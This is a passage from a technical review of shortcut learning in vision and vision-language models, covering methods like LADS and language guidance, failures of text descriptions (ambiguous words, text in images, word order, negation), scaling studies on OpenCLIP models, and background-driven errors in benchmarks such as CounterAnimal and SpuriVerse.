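Both kinds of mask help much more on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the altered objects than on renditions and sketches, which often have little background. On the ordinary photographs in the first two rows, concept masks raise accuracy slightly and whole-object masks lower it. Directing the model to the whole object accounts for about 80% of the gain on ImageNet-A and more than 90% on ObjectNet, so naming the parts adds little. The gains on those two datasets were just as large for the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned to rely less on backgrounds in general. The paper's main results give a different figure, 54.3%, for the same model and method on ObjectNet, so comparisons within a table are more trustworthy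 than the absolute numbers.

Elisha and colleagues did not test the method on Waterbirds or report worst-group accuracy. There is reason to expect it to do poorly there, because they want the model to use helpful context, and they mention water as evidence for a duck. A language model that lists "water" among the features of a waterbird would direct the classifier to the shortcut.

### Simulating the missing combinations

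Another approach is to create the conflict cases that the training data lack. Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, do this with embeddings, so they never have to produce a picture. For Waterbirds, the user supplies the class names and two settings, "in the forest" and "on the water". Their method, LADS, then works as follows:

1. Zero-shot CLIP decides whether each training image shows a forest or water.
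2. A small network f learns to move the image's embedding z to the other setting. For a landbird in the forest, it minimizes 1 − cos(f(z) − z, d), where d is the embedding of "a landbird on the water" minus that of "a landbird in the forest".
3. A second loss penalizes f if zero-shot CLIP no longer assigns the moved embedding to the right class.
4. A linear probe trains on the original and the moved embeddings together.

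If the simulation works, fully confounded data become balanced, and the probe can no longer do well by using the background. Dunlap and colleagues tested LADS on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict cases in the training or validation images, a stricter test than Petryk and colleagues used. Across this dataset and one of colored digits, LADS was almost twice as accurate on the unseen combinations as ordinary fine-tuned models.

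The second loss has a weakness on Waterbirds, because zero-shot CLIP often misclassifies a landbird on water as a waterbird. The network f could lower this loss by partly undoing the background change, which would weaken the simulated conflict between bird and background. *LARE* (2024) also points out that LADS produces only one new setting for each description and so misses the variety of real backgrounds.

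CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so a developer can even train it without images. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) uses GPT-4o to write a balanced set of descriptions and trains on those. A developer who has labeled images can also use descriptions during fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues that detects descriptions of the shortcut and fine-tunes with them to separate the shortcut from the class.

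### Training with class descriptions alone

The methods so far rely on a model that has learned from images and text together. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained only on text can help an ordinary image classifier, using two forms of guidance. In the explicit form, a language model embeds a written description of each class, and an extra loss, (λ/N²)‖S_v − S_l‖², penalizes differences between two tables of similarities for each batch of N images. S_v contains the similarities between the images' features, and S_l contains those between the descriptions of their classes. The implicit form passes the image features through a frozen part of a language model before they reach the classifier, and uses no descriptions.

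The experiments used three datasets with strong shortcuts: Tinted-CIFAR10, Skewed-CelebA and Waterbirds. In Tinted-CIFAR10, each of the ten classes of small pictures has its own color tint. In Skewed-CelebA, the task is to tell men from women, and in the training data nearly all the blond people are women and nearly all the others are men.

| Test images | No guidance | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
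|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted-CIFAR10, overall | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Skewed-CelebA, overall | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Non-blond men | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blond women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Non-blond women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Waterbirds, overall | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
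| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Guidance improved accuracy on every conflict group, most of all on non-blond women. But the guided classifiers still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land, and their accuracy on the tinted pictures was little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Much of the gain doesn't depend on what the descriptions mean. On Skewed-CelebA, explicit guidance kept about 70% of the improvement when the descriptions were deliberately mismatched, and 55% when the language model had random weights. Implicit guidance kept about two-thirds when the language model's trained weights were shuffled.

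The formula helps to explain this, because the explicit loss uses only the similarities between descriptions. A task with two classes has just one such similarity, between "man" and "woman" or between "landbird" and "waterbird". The language model therefore supplies a single number for how far apart the two classes should be, and no information about whether birds or backgrounds define them. Gowda and colleagues' results are good evidence that this kind of extra training can weaken a shortcut, but not much evidence that the classifier used a description to identify which concept to learn.

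### What the user has to name

The methods differ in how much the user must know about the problem beforehand:

| Method | What the user supplies | What identifies the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Class descriptions | Nothing |
| GALS | The kind of object, such as "bird" | Nothing |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | Class names | Nothing; a language model lists features of each class |
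| Calibrated removal | Class descriptions and the shortcut | The user |
| LADS | Class names and a guess at the shortcut | The user |
| RoboShot | A description of the task | A language model |
| Bias-to-Text | A judgment about candidate words | Captions of the model's errors |

Developers can nearly always name the intended concept, since they set the task. This makes GALS easy to apply, and it was also among the most helpful methods on fully confounded data. Naming the shortcut allows a more direct correction, but the developer must first notice it. RoboShot can instead use a language model to generate descriptions of familiar shortcuts, such as water behind waterbirds. These descriptions are less likely to include accidents of data collection, such as the weather on the days when tanks were photographed.

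Accidental shortcuts of that kind are easier to recognize than to think of. Bias-to-Text writes captions for the images that a classifier gets wrong, and the user looks through them for words that suggest a shortcut. If "forest" keeps appearing in the captions of misclassified waterbirds, the user can see that the background is causing the errors and give "forest" to one of the other methods. But the classifier has to make some errors first, so with fully confounded data the user would still need labeled conflict cases from elsewhere.

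## Where do written descriptions fail?

Some written descriptions fail because a word is ambiguous, and a developer can fix those by adding words, for example to show whether "crane" means the bird or the machine. Adding words helps much less when the model ignores word order or the word "not", or when it associates a shortcut with the class itself.

### Words with several senses and compound nouns

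Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for images that CLIP matches to a class description for an unexpected reason. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each image's embedding as a sum of a few components from a list of 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognizable, such as clip art or car logos. The contribution of component j to the match between an image and a description is roughly

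R_j ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j,

where a_j is the component's strength in the image and y is the cosine similarity of image and description. This estimates how much the similarity would fall without the component.

The team measured each component's usual contribution on real images of a class. In other images that also strongly matched the class description, they flagged any component that contributed at least three standard deviations more than usual. For the class "crane", meaning the bird, a component for construction machinery would be flagged. They checked the flagged components by hand and found 232 failure cases, which had four kinds of cause.

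They tested how well several CLIP models separate the true images from the misleading ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random true image scores higher than a random misleading one. They also tried enriching the descriptions, either by using ImageNet's full class names, which often add a synonym ("mouse, computer mouse"), or by putting the name into phrases such as "an image of a mouse".

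| Cause of failure | Cases | Change in AUROC, full names | Change in AUROC, full names and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with several senses | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text inside the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

A synonym helps most with words that have several senses, because it rules out the wrong senses. It helps less with compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", presumably because an image can match "Egyptian" without showing a cat, even when the name is complete. Larger CLIP models generally did better.

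Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings handled ambiguous names and text in images much better than written descriptions did. A linear classifier learns to recognize a crane from pictures of the bird and never uses the word "crane", so it can't confuse the bird with the machine. The comparison is somewhat biased against the descriptions, though, because the researchers collected these images by searching for ones that descriptions got wrong.

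### Text inside images

The words in HappyFaces create a similar ambiguity, since "happy" fits both a smile and the letters HAPPY. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which Goh and colleagues attached a handwritten label to an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever the label said. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), Goh and colleagues explained that some of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept in any format, pictured or written. If so, HappyFaces should be an especially hard case, because the misleading word names the concept the classifier is supposed to detect.

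*Dyslexify* (2025) links the weakness to CLIP's training on text. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so recognizing those words helps CLIP find the right caption. *Not What You Asked For* cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models on real photographs by an average of 26%.

A fuller description can help here too. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) gave CLIP options such as "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it", and CLIP avoided almost all of these errors. For HappyFaces, a developer could write four descriptions, one for each combination of expression and word, and keep only the expression from the best match. But this requires the developer to have noticed the text. Describing the background in this way also made most of Adila and colleagues' models worse on Waterbirds.

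### Who does what to whom

CLIP has a single embedding for a whole caption, so it can distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse" only if that embedding records word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. CLIP's accuracy was 62% when the wrong caption swapped two objects' attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Guessing would give 50% on each. Another model, BLIP, assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse."

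Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles word order poorly because its pretraining allows a shortcut. A random batch of training captions will rarely contain two with the same words in a different order, so the set of words identifies the right caption almost as well as the full sentence does. When they shuffled the words in standard image-search tests, most models lost little accuracy. Adding captions with swapped words to the training batches created conflict cases, in which the set of words is no longer enough to identify the right caption, and this improved the results considerably.

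Winoground, another benchmark from 2022, has 400 cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. A model gets credit only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images. Random guessing scores 16.7%. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 8.75% for CLIP and 13.25% for SigLIP 2-Giant, a much newer model of the same type. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model from April 2025, and an estimate of 85.5% for people.

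Zhu and colleagues argue that this scoring hides some of the models' ability. Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.31 with the other, while the second scores 0.27 with its own and 0.24 with the other. The model gets no credit because it matches the first image to the wrong caption, even though the correct pairing has the higher total, 0.57 against 0.55. When they scored models by these totals, a SigLIP model's score rose from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 91.38%. But guessing gives 50% under this method, so the SigLIP result is less impressive than it looks. Comparing totals also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. A developer classifying one photograph at a time doesn't have that information, so the original, stricter score is closer to ordinary use.

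### Is one embedding enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training data can't fully solve the problem. They prove that if a CLIP-like space represents the objects in images ideally, it can't also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, or negation. The first step is to show that the ideal embedding of an image with two objects is a sum of the two objects' embeddings. If attributes add up in the same way, a simplified version of the trouble is

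(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere).

Actual CLIP embeddings are not such simple sums. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes to name the color of a particular object in two-object scenes. On new combinations of color and object, the probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from caption embeddings. But when CLIP itself had to match an image to one of two captions that differed only in which object had which color, it was right only 56% of the time. As a control, the team trained encoders to record which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, so high probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, especially for captions. However, applying a single linear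 transformation to the caption embeddings, trained with swapped captions, improved CLIP's matching, which suggests that much of the information about which object has which color is present but not used when CLIP compares images with captions.

Matching images to captions phrase by phrase improves scores even without further training. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, split "a black cat and a white dog" into "black cat" and "white dog", found the part of the image that best matched each phrase, and averaged the similarities for the phrases and the full caption. They tested five models on computer-generated scenes with swapped attributes, scored as strictly as Winoground. With one embedding per image and caption, the models averaged between 1.4% and 8.5%. Matching by phrase raised this to between 24.9% and 56.4%.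 Most of the models then handled swapped colors easily, scoring up to 97.4%, but none exceeded 18.1% on swapped sizes, possibly because cropping an object removes the surroundings that show how large it is.

Chat models that process an image and a sentence together don't compare a single embedding of each. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, compared four of these models with CLIP and ten others. They replaced one detail at a time, such as "sofa" with "chair", first in a short sentence about that detail and then in a full caption. With the short sentences, the chat models chose correctly 86% to 90% of the time, and CLIP 69.5%. With the full caption, each of these five models lost about 2% of its accuracy or less. Most of CLIP's errors on this test therefore come from failing to recognize the detail, not from losing it in a long sentence. However, this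 test is easier than swapping, because a model can notice that an image contains no chair without knowing which object has which attribute.

More complex captions remained a problem for every kind of model. On a separate test, the chat models were the most accurate, but their accuracy fell fastest as captions grew. Adding attributes to a caption made it harder for the models to detect a wrong attribute, while adding objects or relations had little effect on this. All four chat models are small and openly available (the largest has 12 billion parameters), so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

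### Negation

The zero-shot example of "a photo of a smiling person" and "a photo of a person who is not smiling" depends on the word "not", which has little effect on CLIP's output. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested whether models could pick the correct one of four sentences about an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct sentence named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent, as in "this image does not include a cat".

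The models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. They often chose a sentence stating that a clearly visible object was absent, as one would expect if the embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" are almost the same. Increasing the image network from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help.

A likely cause is that pretraining data has limited coverage of negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that those captions often don't fit their images. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on millions of artificial captions with negations, which raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. Some gains of this kind may be overstated. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that matching words to objects also raises scores on standard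 image-search tests, and *Not Just What's There* says the fine-tuned models generalize poorly to other kinds of data.

These studies examined CLIP-type models, so they don't show how well chat models handle negation. With CLIP, a developer could replace "not smiling" with "frowning", but this leaves out neutral faces. Telling CLIP to ignore the written word would be no more reliable, because the instruction mentions the word and depends on CLIP to process the negation.

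### Associations that more words do not remove

Even a clear, affirmative description can introduce a shortcut, as "waterbird" did because it is close to water in CLIP's text embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues' results suggest that making such a description more precise does not remove the shortcut. Richer descriptions helped with the other three causes but left the spurious correlations unchanged. A synonym for "waterbird" would identify the bird more precisely, but it would probably be just as close to water. However, the team tried only fuller names and neutral phrases, not descriptions that name the shortcut.

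Descriptions were still less affected by these correlations than linear classifiers trained on the same model's image embeddings. The linear classifiers may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on ImageNet images, and many of the test cases came from an earlier catalog of ImageNet shortcuts. On Waterbirds, however, a linear probe on the larger CLIP model beat plain descriptions.

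Labels can introduce a shortcut. For example, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin images, and it learned to treat a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They weakened the shortcut by randomly varying the red component during training, after which the same change lowered that accuracy by only about 5 points. But they had to identify the component first, and no user would think to name some shortcuts, such as traces left by a particular camera.

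### Concepts without a word

A developer may have examples of a concept but no word for it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding a new word to Gemma, a small Google language model. They appended "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in place of the "~", and paired each question with one answer that showed the concept and one that did not. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new word.

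They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the word with the explanation and measured whether the model behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's ordinary behavior and 100% is the behavior in the training examples:

| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
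| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The method controls the model well, but the explanations are less dependable for helping people understand what the model has learned. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, but a person reading "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it meant brevity. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that researchers do not yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

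An explanation can also pass the check while describing something other than what the developer wanted. The long explanation for wrong answers described replies with random characters, cut-off sentences and refusals to engage. It scored higher than the training examples because such replies are certainly not correct, but a developer who wanted plausible mistakes would not accept them.

The larger problem is that the new word gets its meaning entirely from examples. If every training answer that shows the concept is also short, the word could mean either the concept or "short". Hewitt and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained three words together, for answers that were short, contained many numbers, or were more probable according to Gemini, a stronger model. When they asked only for a probable answer, 67% of the replies qualified, and 63% were also short. When they asked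 for an answer that was both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and the share that counted as probable fell to 24%.

That was still more than the 10% they got by asking for numbers alone, so the word had acquired some meaning beyond "short". The two requests also conflict, which may account for part of the drop. Neologism learning gives the developer a convenient name for whatever the examples taught and an explanation that may reveal a mistake, but the examples still need to include conflict cases.

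### Misread descriptions and unsettled ones

A developer can ask several people to judge the same cases to find out whether errors come from the model or the description. Gandhi and colleagues' annotators chose the correct caption about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for CLIP. The meaning was clear to people, so the gap measures how often the model gets that meaning wrong.

People don't always agree so well. *Winoground* (2022) reports that human annotators scored 93% on cases with symbolic images, but only 41% on a small set whose captions depend on idiom or an ambiguous phrase. The developer can rewrite a sentence that has two readings. But if people have not settled the concept itself, as with "death" when surgeons first learned to stop and restart hearts, someone has to decide what it should cover before anyone can write a correct description.

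## Do shortcuts disappear as vision models grow?

Larger vision models tend to rely less on a single shortcut, but size helps little when two shortcuts point to the same wrong answer. The training data seem to matter more. The broadest evidence comes from a July 2026 study of 194 models, though some of its results depend on the wording of the class descriptions.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested nearly every model in OpenCLIP, a public repository of CLIP-type models. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. All the models classified images zero-shot, so their scores reflect the concepts they have before any fine-tuning.

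### One shortcut and two

The first test is hair color in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. The descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with golden hair", do not include gender.

The second test, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Each image shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations give eight groups. In the full conflict cases, neither the background nor the object matches the car, as when a pickup truck is on a city street beside a traffic light. The descriptions name only types of car, such as "sedan" for city cars and "pickup" for country cars, because the word "country" could match the scenery.

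Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by accuracy and measured how well the two rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, hair color | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
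| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicts accuracy well on ImageNet, less well on hair color, and hardly at all on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of UrbanCars accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

Large models often differ from small ones in more than size, so the team also compared models that differ only in size. They found 11 sets of models with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares the network divides an image into), which gave 26 comparisons. The larger model scored higher on ImageNet in 25 of the 26, by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all of them. On average, it scored 0.6 points lower on hair color and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

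Model size has no dependable effect on UrbanCars results, although larger models did worse on average. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The average loss comes from the nine comparisons between SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, where the larger model scored about 15 points lower on average. In the other 17, it scored about 1.5 points higher on average. Individual results also vary widely. In one set of three CLIP models, accuracy went from 48.0% to 26.8% and then to 55.6% as size increased.

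Splitting the UrbanCars results by type of conflict helps explain the pattern. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the second object both agree with the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicts, 0.25 when only the second object does, and 0.16 when both do. Sarridis and colleagues think larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy is at least 0.50 in all four cases.

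Careful selection of the training data may also help. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion examples, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The team attributes the entire 25-point gap to curation, but the two averages cover different kinds of models, and models trained on another filtered collection of about two billion examples averaged only 62.8%. When only the dataset changed, comparisons also tended to favor larger and curated collections, so the evidence that curation helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

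The study includes only two tests of shortcuts, and its largest model is small by the standards of late 2026. The wording of the descriptions also affects the result. When the team repeated the tests with 80 standard templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That correlation is weak, but it is unlikely to be due to chance across 194 models.

The wording of the descriptions may also explain a large disagreement with earlier work. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, reported a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on UrbanCars for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. None of the 194 models in the later study scored that high, and those trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7%. Their figure for Waterbirds, 83.6%, is also far above the 45.3% that Chuang and colleagues found for a CLIP model of the same design.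 If different descriptions caused these gaps, a developer could gain more by rewording the descriptions than by switching to a larger model.

### Polar bears on grass

Both of these tests use shortcuts that researchers chose in advance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead looked for shortcuts that CLIP had learned from the web. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal and has about 7,200 "easy" photographs and 5,900 "hard" ones. That CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

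Some of the difference for that model is a product of the selection, since the team picked the backgrounds on which it did worst. But other CLIP models did worse on the hard photographs too:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
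| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than most of the CLIP models, although CLIP models usually lose less on sketches and renditions. The comparison favors the ImageNet classifiers because the team selected the photographs using CLIP's errors. Even so, it shows that a model that is robust to changes of style isn't necessarily robust to unusual backgrounds.

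Larger CLIP models and filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. Sarridis and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of data mattered more consistently than model size. Two differences between the studies could explain this apparent contradiction. CounterAnimal has only one shortcut, the background, and model size also helped in UrbanCars when only the background conflicted. The CounterAnimal comparison also covered a much narrower range of dataset sizes, so it could easily miss an effect that appears between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples.

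Wang, Lin and colleagues also proved that matching images with captions doesn't protect a simplified linear version of CLIP from shortcuts when a prominent background nearly always accompanies an object, because the model learns to match the background with the object's name. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each of nine classes usually had its own background color. Training on captions made the models no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the color.

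### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The hard photographs in CounterAnimal may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden, and a flamingo in flight has a different shape from one standing in water. To check, Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation program to cut out the animals and put them on plain gray. The drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds were the only cause.

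The method chose the cutout that most resembled the correct animal, which requires knowing the answer. A version that didn't use the answer left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. On UrbanCars, the first version raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 100%, and the second raised it to 95.2%. Context therefore explains most of the errors in the artificial images but less than half of the drop in the natural ones.

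Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, make the same objection with a different method. They group similar patches of an image and block the model's access to one group at a time. The more the image's similarity to the predicted class falls, the more that group contributed to the prediction. They classify an error as background-driven if the important regions lie mostly outside the object. By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of CLIP's errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. In most errors, CLIP confused similar species, such as when it mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while relying on regions of the cat itself. Some correct answers depended on the background, such as when CLIP identified a water ouzel from the surrounding water.

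These shares imply that background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of a 14.5-point drop, whereas removing the background eliminated 6.5 points of a 15.0-point drop. The two teams used different CLIP models, and their methods also measure different things. If a jaguar's features give "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equal scores, a savanna background might change CLIP's answer to "cheetah" even though the cat contributes most to the score. Agarwal and colleagues would count that error as a confusion between species, although replacing the background with gray could correct it.

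They built a new test, COVAR, to separate these causes. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. They then made 11 more versions of each edited image by changing properties such as the object's size, the viewpoint and the rotation, which made 396,000 images in total. Changing the background alone lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 24 points, although the editing may also have altered some of the objects. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

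Of the changes they tried, making the object smaller increased reliance on the background the most. The table shows five of the 18 models they tested:

| Model | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, smaller object | Errors due to background, new background | Errors due to background, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
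| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

The larger models make fewer errors, but the background causes about the same share of them. When the object is small, the background causes errors on about 22% of all images for ViT-B/16 and 18% for ViT-H/14, the most accurate model. The difference is bigger between the models in the first two rows, which differ mainly in patch size. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches, which may hide the details of a small object. Sarridis and colleagues also found that larger patches lowered accuracy on UrbanCars, by 6.8 points on average.

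### Shortcuts in chat models

Chat models can answer open questions about a picture, so a test of a few fixed classes covers only a small part of what they do. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started their search for shortcuts from the 11,225 of about 56,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o proposed a shortcut for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of the proposals.

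To test each proposal, the team generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. One question was about the weather, and the suspected feature was an open umbrella, which could lead a model to answer "rainy" under a sunny sky. The team kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 shortcuts, each with one original photograph and ten generated images. Many involve objects that usually occur together, or a prominent object that draws the model away from the one in the question. The team then tested 15 chat models, including these:

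| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the shortcut | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
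| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original photographs. This is expected for GPT-4o, since the team chose the photographs because it had failed on them. The generated images are a fairer test, particularly for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to select the cases. Both were still more than 30 points less accurate on these images than on ordinary questions. Size made no consistent difference, and the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both kinds of shortcut image.

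A warning in the prompt helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o to list possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The team trained two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on original photographs of others:

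| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and that they had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the answer that the most noticeable feature suggests, since that answer is wrong in every generated training image. This strategy would work on new shortcuts and fail on ordinary questions, which matches the fine-tuned models' results. It doesn't work on the mixed data in the last row, yet both models kept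 much of their improvement there, which is better evidence that they learned something general.

Slightly newer evidence doesn't show a clear improvement. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tests whether changes in context make chat models report objects that aren't in the picture. It finds that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be much more susceptible than older ones that do worse on general benchmarks, and that closed models are not significantly better than open ones. It attributes the greater susceptibility to larger training sets. But for CLIP models, Dreyer and colleagues found that larger versions generally coped better with misleading images. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the much stronger chat models of late 2026 could do better.

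### Traces of the camera

Vision models can use some features that people can't easily see, unlike an umbrella or a snowy background. Every photograph carries faint traces of the camera, its settings and the way software later compressed the file. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) shows that these traces correlate with what is in the picture. In a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

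To test whether such correlations affect a model, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how many of its images used that setting. The stronger the link, the more the trained network relied on traces of compression. Strong links also made it less accurate on the original images and better at identifying the camera's manufacturer, which the experiment had not linked to the classes. CLIP models trained on web photographs showed a similar effect when the team strengthened the natural link between captions and camera settings.

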